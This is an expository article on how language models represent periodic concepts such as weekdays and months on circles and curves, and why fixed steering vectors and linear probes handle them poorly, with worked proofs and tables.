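# Steering, Patching, Probing and Erasing Concepts That Lie on Circles or Curves in Neural Networks

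## What does it mean for a model to store a concept on a circle?

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the activations of interest usually sit in the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Mistral 7B, a small open model used in several experiments on this subject, has 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out how these vectors encode things a person would name, such as the language of a text, the mood of a film review or the day of the week.

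Some of these concepts are periodic, meaning their values cycle back to the start. Monday follows Sunday, January follows December, and a compass heading of 359 degrees is almost north. Several language models store each value of such a concept at its own position on a closed loop.

The shape of the loop affects four common operations. Probing trains a simple predictor to read a concept's value from the activations. Steering changes activations during a run to shift the output towards a chosen value. Patching replaces an activation, or part of it, with its counterpart from another input and records how the output changes. Erasing edits activations so that a predictor can no longer recover the concept. The usual methods for probing, steering and erasing assume that the concept lies along a straight line.

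### The one-direction picture

That assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues, in which a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language software assigned to words, where the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "king" plus a constant male-to-female vector.

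If a concept has a direction, a single vector along that direction can be used to measure, change and remove the concept. The dot product of the activation with the vector measures how much of the concept is present. Adding a multiple of the vector raises or lowers that amount, and a fixed vector added this way is called a steering vector. Subtracting the activation's component along the vector removes the concept.

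Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that at least some are. They list circles among the counterexamples to the strong form, along with the spirals that other groups report for numbers. These counterexamples don't contradict the weak form, but they consider it so loose that evidence can hardly refute it.

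A single direction suits a concept that comes in amounts, such as positive or negative sentiment, but not one that repeats in a cycle, such as the days of the week. If we number the days along a line from Monday as 1 to Sunday as 7, Sunday is six steps from Monday, the largest gap on the line, although the two days are neighbours.

### Seven days on a unit circle

A circle fixes this but needs one more number to specify each day's position. On a circle of radius 1, Monday can be at 0 degrees, with each later day 360/7 (about 51.43) degrees further around. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses these positions as targets when fitting circles to a model's activations.

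| Day | Angle (degrees) | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.43 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.86 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.29 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.71 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.14 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.57 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Sunday and Tuesday are now both a straight-line distance of 0.87 from Monday, while Thursday and Friday are both 1.95 away. The cosine alone does not identify the day, because Tuesday and Sunday both have a cosine of 0.62 and differ only in their sines. The sine is different for each of the seven days, but it does not identify every point on the circle, because a sine of 0 fits both Monday and the point opposite it, midway between Thursday and Friday.

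Inside a model the circle occupies a plane somewhere among thousands of dimensions. Write **u** and **v** for two perpendicular unit vectors that span this plane, θ for the day's angle and r for the radius. The activation is then

activation = average + r (cos θ · **u** + sin θ · **v**) + everything else the token carries.

A two-dimensional part of the activation with this form is a circular feature.

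### One angle, two or more dimensions

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) treats a concept as the space of values it can take. A continuous map gives each value its own point in activation space, and together these points form a representation manifold, which is a curve for a timeline and a loop for a cycle. The word "dimension" can describe either the manifold itself or the linear subspace it occupies. A loop of weekdays has one intrinsic dimension, because a single angle (its intrinsic coordinate) fixes the position on it. The smallest linear subspace that contains the loop has two dimensions if the loop is a flat circle, and more if it bends out of its plane.

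Loops in real models can bend out of a flat plane. Engels and colleagues had drawn the weekday and month features of Mistral 7B as flat rings in two-dimensional plots. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted the same features in three dimensions and found that the points also rise and fall along the third axis.

The bending is a sum of harmonics. The first harmonic goes round once per cycle of the concept. The second goes round twice in its own plane, so every angle in the table doubles, and the days around that circle run Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Seven evenly spaced days allow at most three harmonics, which together span six dimensions, the most that seven points can span around their average.

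Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive how large each harmonic should be in word embeddings. For a cyclic concept with many evenly spaced values, the radius of the nth harmonic is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²). Here σ, measured in half-cycles, describes how slowly two words become less likely to appear together as the times they name get further apart. If σ is 1, the second harmonic has about 52 per cent of the first one's radius and the third about 35 per cent. Because the first harmonic is the largest, a plot of the two largest components shows a plain circle.

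Month embeddings roughly match this prediction. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, built them from a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia and found two planes in which the months form a circle. The median angle between consecutive months was 31 degrees in one plane and 66 in the other, compared with ideal values of 30 and 60. Plotting the first circle against one component of the second harmonic, which rises and falls twice per turn, gives a three-dimensional saddle shape that the literature calls a "Pringle".

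Extra dimensions may be useful to the model as well as a by-product of its data. Each layer acts on activations largely through linear operations, and Modell and colleagues point out that the bends in a curve determine which functions of the concept these operations can extract. From a flat weekday circle, a linear readout can produce only a single smooth wave over the week, so it cannot return exactly 1 on Saturday and Sunday and 0 on the other five days. With all three harmonics, a linear readout with a constant term can produce any pattern over the seven days, including that one.

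### In what sense a circle is still linear

Engels and colleagues settled on the position that circles contradict only one of the two claims in the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line. The other claim is that a model's state is a sum of a few representations at a time, drawn from a very large stock. A circular feature still lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace and still adds to whatever else the activation carries, so Engels and colleagues accept the word "linear" in that sense. They call the feature multi-dimensional because the subspace has more than one dimension. Their paper's title suggests that circles refute linear representation altogether, and an earlier version of the title set off a dispute over this point.

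Modell also argues that curved manifolds are compatible with linear representation, and that their shape determines what a linear projection can recover. In the weekday example, a linear projection can recover the cosine and sine of the angle, but computing the angle from those two numbers takes a non-linear step.

### When two dimensions form one feature

Any two unrelated quantities can be plotted in a plane, so finding points in a plane is weak evidence that a feature is really two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues therefore ask whether a candidate feature is irreducible. A feature is reducible if some shift and rotation of the axes splits it into two simpler parts that can be treated separately. They identify two ways this can happen.

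In a separable feature, the two parts are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as a likely example. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points is also separable, because it can always be rotated so that its coordinates are independent. The weekday circle is not separable, because a cosine of 0.62 leaves only two of the seven days possible, and so only two values for the sine.

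In a mixture, the two parts never occur together, as when a model gives each breed of dog its own axis. One part is zero whenever the other is active, so many of the points lie on a single line. A circle has no such line. For example, a straight line can pass through at most two of the seven weekday points.

Activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no definition with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between the two axes over all rotations. They estimate it by trying 1,000 angles. A high separability index, despite the name, means that the feature is hard to separate. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around a single straight line. An irreducible feature scores high on separability and low on mixture.

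Both scores describe how the points are distributed and ignore the model's behaviour, which Engels and colleagues list as one limitation of their definition. They considered a definition based on interventions but set it aside because it needs a chosen set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search.

### How the circles came to light

The search used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a single direction, so a large autoencoder spreads many entries around a circle, each covering a short arc. Two entries would be enough to span the circle's plane, but almost every point would then need both at once, and training penalises the use of many entries. Neighbouring entries point in similar directions, so an algorithm that groups similar entries can gather the whole ring.

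Engels and colleagues checked this argument on artificial data. They hid two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space, trained an autoencoder with 64 entries, and recovered both circles almost exactly. On language models the method has three steps:

1. Group the dictionary entries by the similarity of their directions.
2. Rebuild the activations from one group at a time, switching off all other entries.
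3. Look for irreducible shapes in the rebuilt points, by eye or with the two scores.

In the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), they sorted about 25,000 entries from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 by hand. Three groups showed days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century in order around a ring. In Mistral 7B, 65,536 entries from layer 8 gave about 2,700 groups, of which they looked through some 2,000. They found rings for days and months again, but not for years. On the Mistral rings, a "weekend" cluster also fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

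It is less clear whether the scores alone would have identified these circles. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 groups by the two scores combined, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Under another reasonable way of combining the scores, months dropped to 105th. They found few other interpretable features of this kind, and do not know whether few exist or the method misses them. The year ring also differs from the other two because years do not repeat. Modell and colleagues examined the same GPT-2 activations in three dimensions and treat them as a winding curve with two ends, along which the years are almost in order.

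Flat plots of the rings leave out another axis. In most of these groups, the points vary most along what Engels and colleagues call an "intensity" direction, and the circle appears only in the second and third components. The ring's radius changes with intensity, so the figure resembles a cone. The angle gives the day, the distance from the tip gives the strength of the feature, and the unit circle in the weekday example corresponds to one slice of the cone.

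GPT-2 has all three circles but correctly answers only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is", so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues then patched the circles in two stronger models and tested whether positions between the days carry meaning.

### Where the circles come from

The best-developed explanation starts with how often words appear together. Karkada and colleagues find that in Wikipedia the frequency with which two months share a passage, adjusted for how common each month is, depends to a good approximation only on the time between them. In a table of these values, each row is the row above shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors (natural axes) of any such table are sine and cosine waves. Word-embedding models learn the axes with the largest weight, so the once-a-year wave is strongest and the months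 form a ring. The ring remains even when every month-to-month count is deleted, because seasonal words such as "ski" still indicate the time of year. The proof covers only word embeddings; for large language models, the evidence is that measured shapes match the predicted ones. Storan and colleagues rederive the month result and extend the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords and of positions in the night sky. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the month circle in small autoencoders that compress lists of the words in a passage, and found that it disappeared once the autoencoder had room to give each month its own direction. On a related question, Modell and colleagues prove that if the similarity of two nearby representations depends on how close their values are, then distance along the curve is proportional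 to distance in the concept. They do not derive circles from word counts.

Word statistics cannot explain every circle. Small networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) also arrange numbers in rings, even though no two numbers appear together in their training data more often than chance would predict. Prieto and colleagues attribute these rings to the task, which requires the network to represent sines and cosines and calculate with them. When they kept only the dimensions that carry those values, accuracy fell from 100 to 94 per cent; when they removed only those dimensions, it fell to 3 per cent. They leave to future research how to distinguish the two causes in a full-sized language model, where both could contribute to the same ring.

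## Why does adding a fixed vector fail for a periodic concept?

Most research on steering deals with concepts that have two values. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) describes the usual method, which is to average the activations from examples of the unwanted behaviour, do the same for the wanted behaviour, and add the difference between the two averages. A single vector can be enough here because the only change needed is from one value to the other.

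Changing the day of the week can mean three things. Setting it means making the day Tuesday, whatever it was before. Shifting it means moving one day later, so that Monday becomes Tuesday and Thursday becomes Friday. It can also mean passing through the days in between, going from Monday to Thursday by way of Tuesday and Wednesday. On a straight line, all three tasks use the same direction and differ only in distance. On a circle, no single vector can shift every day, but addition can still set a day if the starting day is known or the added vector is very large.

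### The proof

Write h(θ) for the position of a day at angle θ, measured from the centre of the circle, and R_δ for a rotation by δ degrees. "One day later" is a rotation by 51.43 degrees. For a fixed steering vector **s** to have the same effect on every day, it would have to satisfy

h(θ) + **s** = R_δ h(θ) for every θ.

Rearranging gives **s** = (R_δ − I) h(θ), where I is the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. The left side is the same for every day, so it equals the average of the right side over the cycle. The days balance around the centre, so h(θ) averages to zero, and because R_δ − I is linear, the right side does too. Therefore **s** is zero, and adding it doesn't shift the day.

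Unless δ is a whole number of turns, R_δ − I sends different points to different places. A fixed vector therefore can't shift both Monday and Thursday correctly, and it can produce the exact shift for at most one point on the circle.

The result holds even if the loop is uneven or bends out of a plane. Take the centroid of each day, meaning the average activation over prompts that mention it, and let the seven centroids lie anywhere in any number of dimensions. If each centroid were the previous one plus **s**, seven steps would lead from Monday back to Monday while adding 7**s**, so **s** would have to be zero and all seven centroids would coincide. Real rings are somewhat uneven. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps of 44.33 to 59.81 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

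Averaging the differences between consecutive days does not give a usable "next day" vector. If the mean covers all seven differences, from Tuesday minus Monday through Monday minus Sunday, it is exactly zero, because each day's centroid is added once and subtracted once. If it leaves out Monday minus Sunday, which is an easy mistake with a list that runs from Monday to Sunday, it is one sixth of Sunday minus Monday. Adding that vector to Monday moves it toward Sunday, the previous day.

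### One vector, seven starting days

The Monday-to-Tuesday vector on the unit circle is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to each day in turn gives the following results.

| Start | New angle (degrees) | Turned by | New radius | Nearest day | Intended day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 51.4 | +51.4 | 1.00 | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | 81.0 | +29.6 | 1.58 | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | 108.8 | +6.0 | 1.86 | Wednesday | Thursday |
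| Thursday | 136.4 | −17.9 | 1.76 | Thursday | Friday |
| Friday | 164.8 | −40.9 | 1.32 | Thursday | Saturday |
| Saturday | 197.9 | −59.3 | 0.63 | Friday | Sunday |
| Sunday | 0.0 | +51.4 | 0.25 | Monday | Monday |

Adding the vector moves only Monday to exactly the right place. It moves Thursday back towards Wednesday, and Friday ends up nearest to Thursday. The direction needed for "one day later" turns by 51.43 degrees with each day, so by Thursday it is 154 degrees from the added vector, nearly the opposite direction.

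Adding the vector moves Sunday to Monday's angle, but only a quarter of the ring's radius from the centre. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday scatter by about 0.23 ring radii, even after they removed the shift that the preceding text applies to all seven days. That scatter is almost as large as the Sunday result's distance from the centre, so it could turn the result towards almost any day.

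Choosing a different vector doesn't help much. Adding any vector turns each point the shorter way round the circle towards the vector's direction. Days less than half a turn behind that direction move forwards, and days less than half a turn ahead of it move backwards. Half a circle holds at most four of the seven evenly spaced days, so every vector fails to move at least three days forwards. The zero vector gives the lowest mean squared error of any fixed vector. It leaves an average squared distance of 0.75 between the days and their intended positions, while adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector doubles this to 1.51.

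Increasing the strength, the usual remedy when a steering vector has too little effect, does not help either. Starting from Monday, adding twice the vector gives an angle of 81.0 degrees, which is already nearest to Wednesday. As the multiplier grows, the angle approaches 115.7 degrees, the direction of the vector itself, which is still nearest to Wednesday. The angle approaches the same value from every other starting day, so a large enough multiple of a vector built to mean "one day later" sets the day to Wednesday.

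### Setting a day when the start is known

Adding a fixed vector works well when both the starting day and the target day are known. To change Thursday to Tuesday, we can add Tuesday's centroid minus Thursday's, which moves the average Thursday activation exactly onto the average Tuesday one. Seven days give 42 such differences, all computed from seven centroids. Gupta and colleagues use this construction to steer around the ring. They subtract the centroid of the day in the prompt from the prompt's activation, then add the target point on the curve. This preserves whatever made the prompt's activation differ from the average for its day.

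Their measurements on ordinary text help explain why this should carry over from one prompt to another. They took 16-token excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, swapped the last word for each of the other six days, and compared the seven activations. Changing the preceding text moved all seven activations together, with some change of scale, but left their arrangement and orientation largely intact. The difference between two days therefore stays roughly constant across contexts. The same finding counts against using a single shift vector for every day. Adding the same vector to every day moves the whole ring sideways, and in natural text the ring moves this way when the context changes but the day doesn't.

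However, this requires knowing the starting day. In a template such as "On Monday, she missed her train", the experimenter chose it. In free text, a program would have to read it from the words or the activations. Each row of the table below the first shows what happens when the program mistakes another day for Monday.

A program can compute the added vector from the activation itself, without specifying the day. The vector required in the proof, (R_δ − I) h(θ), is a linear function of h(θ), and adding it rotates the activation. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* proposes a more general method in which the added vector is a linear function of the source activation. The paper demonstrates the weakness of fixed translation on a toy classification problem rather than on weekdays in a language model.

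The vector added to set a concept's value can also depend on the current activation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) read the current sine and cosine with linear probes, subtracted those readings and wrote in the target's values. They edited the numerical sums that Llama-3.1-8B computes when it answers questions about months, weekdays and hours. Averaged over prompts, the output moved to the intended target, but they had to write the new values at ten times the original radius. They take this as a sign that the edited features may not fully override the computation that follows.

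### Setting a day by force

A fixed vector can set a day from an unknown start if it is long enough to swamp the starting position. Measure Tuesday's centroid from the centre of the ring and add α times that vector to every day. How large α must be before Tuesday is the nearest day depends on the start:

- From Monday or Wednesday, α must exceed 1.00.
- From Friday or Saturday, three days away, it must exceed 1.80.
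- From Thursday or Sunday, two days away, it must exceed 2.25.

Thursday and Sunday, the days two steps from Tuesday, need the strongest push because they lie almost at right angles to Tuesday's direction. Friday and Saturday need a weaker one because they are nearly opposite Tuesday, so much of the push cancels the original vector and the rest points roughly toward Tuesday. An α of 2.25 or slightly more is therefore enough to move every starting day to Tuesday, while at α = 2 Thursday would still come out as Wednesday.

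The result is closer to Tuesday than to any other day, but it doesn't match Tuesday exactly. Just above the threshold, the new radius ranges from about 1.4 for a Friday or Saturday start to about 3.2 for a prompt that already said Tuesday, and the angle can be almost 26 degrees away from Tuesday's. Bringing every start within 5 degrees of Tuesday requires an α of about 11.4.

Such large radii have side effects. Transformers rescale each activation before a layer reads it, so a larger component in the plane of the ring shrinks the components that carry other information about the token. The radius may also carry meaning, since Gupta and colleagues found that it was 21 to 27 per cent smaller, on average, for prompts split evenly between two days than for prompts that pointed to one. The evidence on how much vector addition harms performance in practice comes from other concepts. *Minimizing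 Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested plain vector addition on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google. Steering that succeeded 30 to 40 per cent of the time lowered performance on other tasks by 10 to 20 per cent. These tests steered the model's general behaviour, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to weekdays.

### The straight path between two days

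Even a source-specific difference that reaches its target can fail at the third task. Adding the difference gradually moves the activation along a chord, the straight line between two points on the circle. If two days are Δ degrees apart, the chord's midpoint is cos(Δ/2) times the circle's radius from the centre. That factor is 0.90 for neighbouring days, 0.62 for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart. Opposite months, such as January and July, are 180 degrees apart, so the chord between them passes through the centre, which is equally far from every month.

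The angle also changes very unevenly along the chord from Monday to Thursday. The first 36 per cent of the chord is nearest to Monday, and the last 36 per cent is nearest to Thursday. Tuesday and Wednesday share the short stretch in between, where the radius is at most 0.36. A model that responds only to a clear weekday signal might skip both days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.1-8B, where probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, adds in its summary, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, that some of the predicted tokens were not days.

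A chain of short additions stays closer to the circle. Going from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and then to Thursday keeps the radius at 0.90 or above, but it takes three different vectors. As the steps get shorter, this method approaches following a smooth curve.

### What direct tests exist

Few experiments have tested whether adding a vector shifts a cyclic concept. The simplest test would add the same "next day" vector to all seven weekdays at the point in the network where their representations form a ring, but it appears to be missing from the literature. The closest existing tests differ from it in important ways.

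In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and found some that turn an item in a sequence into the next one. Such a head multiplies the item's representation by a fixed matrix. A matrix can rotate points, so the proof that adding a fixed vector fails does not apply to it. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, they also tried to change the head's input by adding vectors to it. They had found ten features, one for each remainder when an item's number is divided by ten. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 should make the head treat the word as "seventh" and output "eighth".

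This edit sets a new value from a known starting value, and it worked only partly. When the new remainder was larger than the old one, the edit succeeded in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. It did much worse when the new remainder was smaller, and it could not steer weekdays at all. Gould and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the head's bias towards larger values. Their features also represent remainders after division by 10, whereas weekdays repeat every 7 and months every 12, so the failures are weak evidence about circles.

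The results of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, seem at first to contradict the proof. They gave models prompts containing several worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. They averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over many such prompts and summed the averages into one "function vector". Adding this vector to a prompt without examples made the model perform the task. On six tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. Their wider collection of tasks includes "next item" and "previous item", for which the correct answers to Monday are Tuesday and Sunday respectively.

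One fixed vector can therefore help a model to name the next day, because later layers are non-linear and can combine the added vector with the day in the prompt. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, and concluded that the vectors trigger a computation that later layers carry out. The proof rules out only that the addition itself moves every day to its successor's position. The same limit applies to opposites, which form a cycle of two. If one offset turned "big" into "small" and "small" back into "big", adding it twice would change nothing, so the offset would have to be zero.

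The forum post *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check* comes closest to testing a range of shifts. It applies this method to months in Llama-3.2-3B, extracting twelve vectors, one for each shift from "the same month" to "eleven months later". Each vector's margin is the share of outputs that are correct minus the share that name a month next to the one in the prompt. The average margin excludes shifts for which those two answers are the same or nearly the same. It was +0.35 when the example prompts drew on all twelve months, so the vectors partly worked. When the examples came from only four consecutive months, it fell to −0.70 or −0.94, depending on the months, and the model mostly answered with a neighbouring month regardless of the intended shift.

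Those faulty vectors passed the usual checks. Even the worst set raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26, because a neighbouring month is the right answer for a shift of one or eleven months. No faulty vector had a positive margin at any of 672 combinations of layer and strength. A component common to all twelve shift vectors made up 80 to 95 per cent of each, and the vectors did not form a circle. The results cover one model and one family of tasks, and a second extraction method produced no vectors that worked for the middle shifts. But they show that a gain in average accuracy is poor evidence that a vector shifts a cyclic concept. A fair test has to score each shift and each starting value separately.

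## How do sine and cosine probes read a periodic concept?

A probe needs a target value for each example, and for weekdays the obvious target is the day's number, here from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. A linear readout from a flat circle cannot reproduce the jump from Sunday back to Monday. On the unit circle used earlier, the least-squares fit is

predicted number = 3 − cos θ − 2.08 sin θ,

which gives these results.

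| Day | Number | Readout | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.00 | Wednesday |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 | Tuesday |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.20 | Tuesday |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.00 | Thursday |
| Friday | 4 | 4.80 | Saturday |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.25 | Saturday |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.00 | Friday |

The readout gets only three of the seven days right, even though its R² is 0.66. R² is the share of the target's variance that a readout accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. The largest errors are where the numbering wraps from Sunday back to Monday, with each of those days off by two. The numbering causes these errors, since starting the count on Thursday would move them to Thursday and Wednesday.

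The probe can fit the day numbers more closely when the loop bends out of its plane. Adding the second harmonic raises the best possible R² to 0.87, and adding the third makes the fit exact. But the readout must then fall by six between Sunday and Monday, so a small disturbance there can cause an error of several days. An activation midway between Sunday and Monday still gives a readout of 3, which is Thursday.

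### Two readouts and an angle

A circular probe replaces the day's number with two targets that have no join. For an activation **x**, a concept value z and a period T, it consists of two linear readouts:

- ĉ = **w**_c · **x** + b_c, fitted to cos(2πz/T)
- ŝ = **w**_s · **x** + b_s, fitted to sin(2πz/T)

For weekdays, the period T is 7, so the sine and cosine targets repeat every seven days. Ordinary least squares gives the weights and constants. The only non-linear step comes afterwards, when the two-argument arctangent turns the readouts into an angle, θ̂ = atan2(ŝ, ĉ). Multiplying this angle by T/(2π), or by T/360 if it is in degrees, gives the concept value.

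The ordinary arctangent takes only the ratio ŝ/ĉ, which is the same for opposite points on the circle. If the readouts are ĉ = −0.70 and ŝ = 0.50, the arctangent of their ratio is −35.5 degrees, which is nearest to Sunday. The two-argument arctangent also uses the signs of ŝ and ĉ and returns 144.5 degrees, which corresponds to a value of 2.81 and rounds to Thursday.

The radius, r̂ = √(ĉ² + ŝ²), is a rough measure of confidence because least squares pulls each readout towards the average of the targets that fit the activation. If an activation fits January and July equally well, the two targets cancel and the radius is near 0. If it clearly fits only one month, the radius is near 1. In the example above, the radius is 0.86.

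The radius also changes for reasons other than uncertainty. In the dictionary features that Engels and colleagues found, the radius grows with the strength of the feature. Penalising large weights, a common way to stabilise a regression, shrinks the radius for every input. A radius of 0.5 is therefore useful only when compared with the radii that the same probe gives for clear and ambiguous prompts. A small radius is still a good reason to distrust the angle, because noise of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one.

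### The version with five principal components

Engels and colleagues fitted circular probes to activations at the day's token in questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven days and seven durations give 49 prompts. In Mistral 7B, a readout from the full activation would have 4,096 weights, enough to match any set of targets on 49 examples.

To avoid this, they first reduced the activations to their top five principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They then fitted a 2-by-5 matrix to the cosine and sine targets. The complete readout is

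(ĉ, ŝ) = **P W x**,

where **W** holds the five component directions and **P** is the fitted matrix. Finding **W** does not use the day labels, so the labels determine only ten numbers. The month version has the same form, with a period of 12 and 144 prompts.

This reduction works when the concept accounts for much of the variation between prompts. These prompts differ only in the day and the duration, so the weekday circle is likely to appear in the top five components. In ordinary text, the day of the week would probably account for little of the variation, and the reduction could discard it before the probe was fitted.

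A circular probe also reads only one token position at one layer. When Feucht and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered the circle for the question's day or month across the layers at the token for that day or month. At the prompt's final token, they could not reliably recover a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. So finding a circle at one position doesn't show that the model has one at the position where it works out the answer.

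### Probing numbers at several periods

Ordinary numbers don't repeat, but their last digit repeats every 10 and their odd–even pattern every 2. A Fourier probe treats a number n as an angle of 2πn/T, for a chosen period T, and reads that angle with the same pair of linear fits.

Each period gives different information about a number. On a circle with period 10, the number 14 is at 144 degrees, as are 24 and 34, so the angle identifies the last digit. With period 5, 14 is at 288 degrees, which gives the remainder after division by 5. With period 100, it is at 50.4 degrees, which locates it within the hundred, although neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. Shorter periods separate neighbouring numbers more widely but give many numbers the same angle, and longer periods help to distinguish those numbers.

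Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sums of the form "a+b=", with both numbers between 1 and 100, and took the activation at the last token. At each layer, they fitted a sine and a cosine readout of the total for periods from 1 to 150, rather than selecting particular periods in advance. They could reliably recover periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which emerged in the middle layers.

All six periods divide 100, so they match the decimal system. Numbers that differ by 100, such as 14 and 114, therefore have the same angle on all six circles, and a model that relied on these features alone could not distinguish them.

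Scores at very short and very long periods in such a scan need careful interpretation. With period 1, every whole number has a cosine of 1 and a sine of 0, so a probe can fit perfectly by outputting constants. With period 2, the sine is always 0, and the "circle" is two points on a line. Neighbouring long periods are hard to tell apart. Over the totals' range of 2 to 200, waves with periods of 100 and 110 drift apart by less than a fifth of a turn, so probes for the two should score similarly. Waves with periods of 10 and 11 drift apart by 1.8 turns, so a good score at 10 is much more specific to that period.

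Feucht and colleagues describe their probes as replicating earlier results, including those of Levy and Geva (2025), who probed for individual digits, and Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), who used sinusoidal probes. The two approaches overlap, since a probe with period 10 reads the last digit as a position on a circle. Feucht and colleagues add a test of the same probes on questions about months, weekdays and hours, which bears on how the model calculates its answers.

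### How to tell a real circle from a flexible fit

A circular probe can fit perfectly even when the representations don't form a circle. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the seven weekday centroids span six dimensions around their mean unless they are specially aligned. A linear readout with a constant can then assign them any seven values, so the probe can place the days evenly around a circle in any order. It can fit all 360 possible circular orders exactly, not counting rotations and mirror images as different.

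Reducing the number of dimensions limits this freedom but doesn't remove it. If the probe reads only k of the six dimensions that separate the day centroids, its R² averages k/6 over all possible orders of the days, which is 0.33 for two dimensions and 0.83 for five. Twelve months span up to eleven dimensions, so five of them give an average of 0.45. Using five components makes it much harder for a probe to memorise 49 prompts, but if all five help to distinguish the days, a good fit to the centroids is weak evidence that the days are in calendar order.

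To check the order directly, the experimenter fits the probe to each of the 360 orders with the same procedure and sees where the calendar order ranks. If the order were arbitrary, the calendar order would have a 1 in 360 chance of ranking first.

Two of the other orders can also legitimately score well, because they are the calendar's second and third harmonics. The kth harmonic has the targets cos(2πkz/7) and sin(2πkz/7). Because the days are whole numbers, probing beyond the third harmonic tests nothing new. Tuesday, for example, is at 154.3 degrees on the third harmonic and 205.7 on the fourth, angles with the same cosine and opposite sines. This is true of every day, so the fourth harmonic mirrors the third. Likewise, the fifth mirrors the second and the sixth mirrors the first, while the seventh puts all the days at one point. Twelve months allow six harmonics, the last of which only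 alternates between two values.

Testing on new prompts is also necessary, but it does not test the order of the days. A probe trained with the days in shuffled order can still read new sentences correctly, since it only has to recognise which of the seven days is present. To test the order, the experimenter has to fit the probe to six days and check where it places the seventh. On a flat circle, any three days determine the readouts, so the probe places the seventh correctly. If all seven centroids were equally far from one another, the fit with the smallest weights would put the held-out day directly opposite its correct position, at one sixth of the radius. The experimenter must also exclude the held-out day when computing the principal components.

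For numbers, too, holding out 47 is an easy test for a period-10 probe trained on 37 and 57, which have the same last digit. A harder test holds out every number that ends in 7, to check whether the probe has found a circle of digits or ten unrelated digit labels.

A plot made without labels avoids much of the problem. Engels and colleagues plotted the top two principal components at the day or month token and found the values arranged in a circle at many layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. If the order around a circle were random, seven days would fall in calendar order once in 360 cases, and twelve months once in about 20 million. Searching many layers or planes for the clearest picture makes a chance match more likely, but for months the search would have to be very large before this became a serious concern.

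Even a correct order doesn't show that the shape is a circle, because points along an open curve can also be in order. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare a circle with several rival shapes. Each shape specifies how far apart any two values should be. For dates scaled so that a year has length 1, two dates separated by δ should have a distance of

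2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))

on a circle. On a semicircle the distance is 2 sin(πδ/2). The first formula puts 1 January and 31 December almost together, and the second puts them as far apart as possible.

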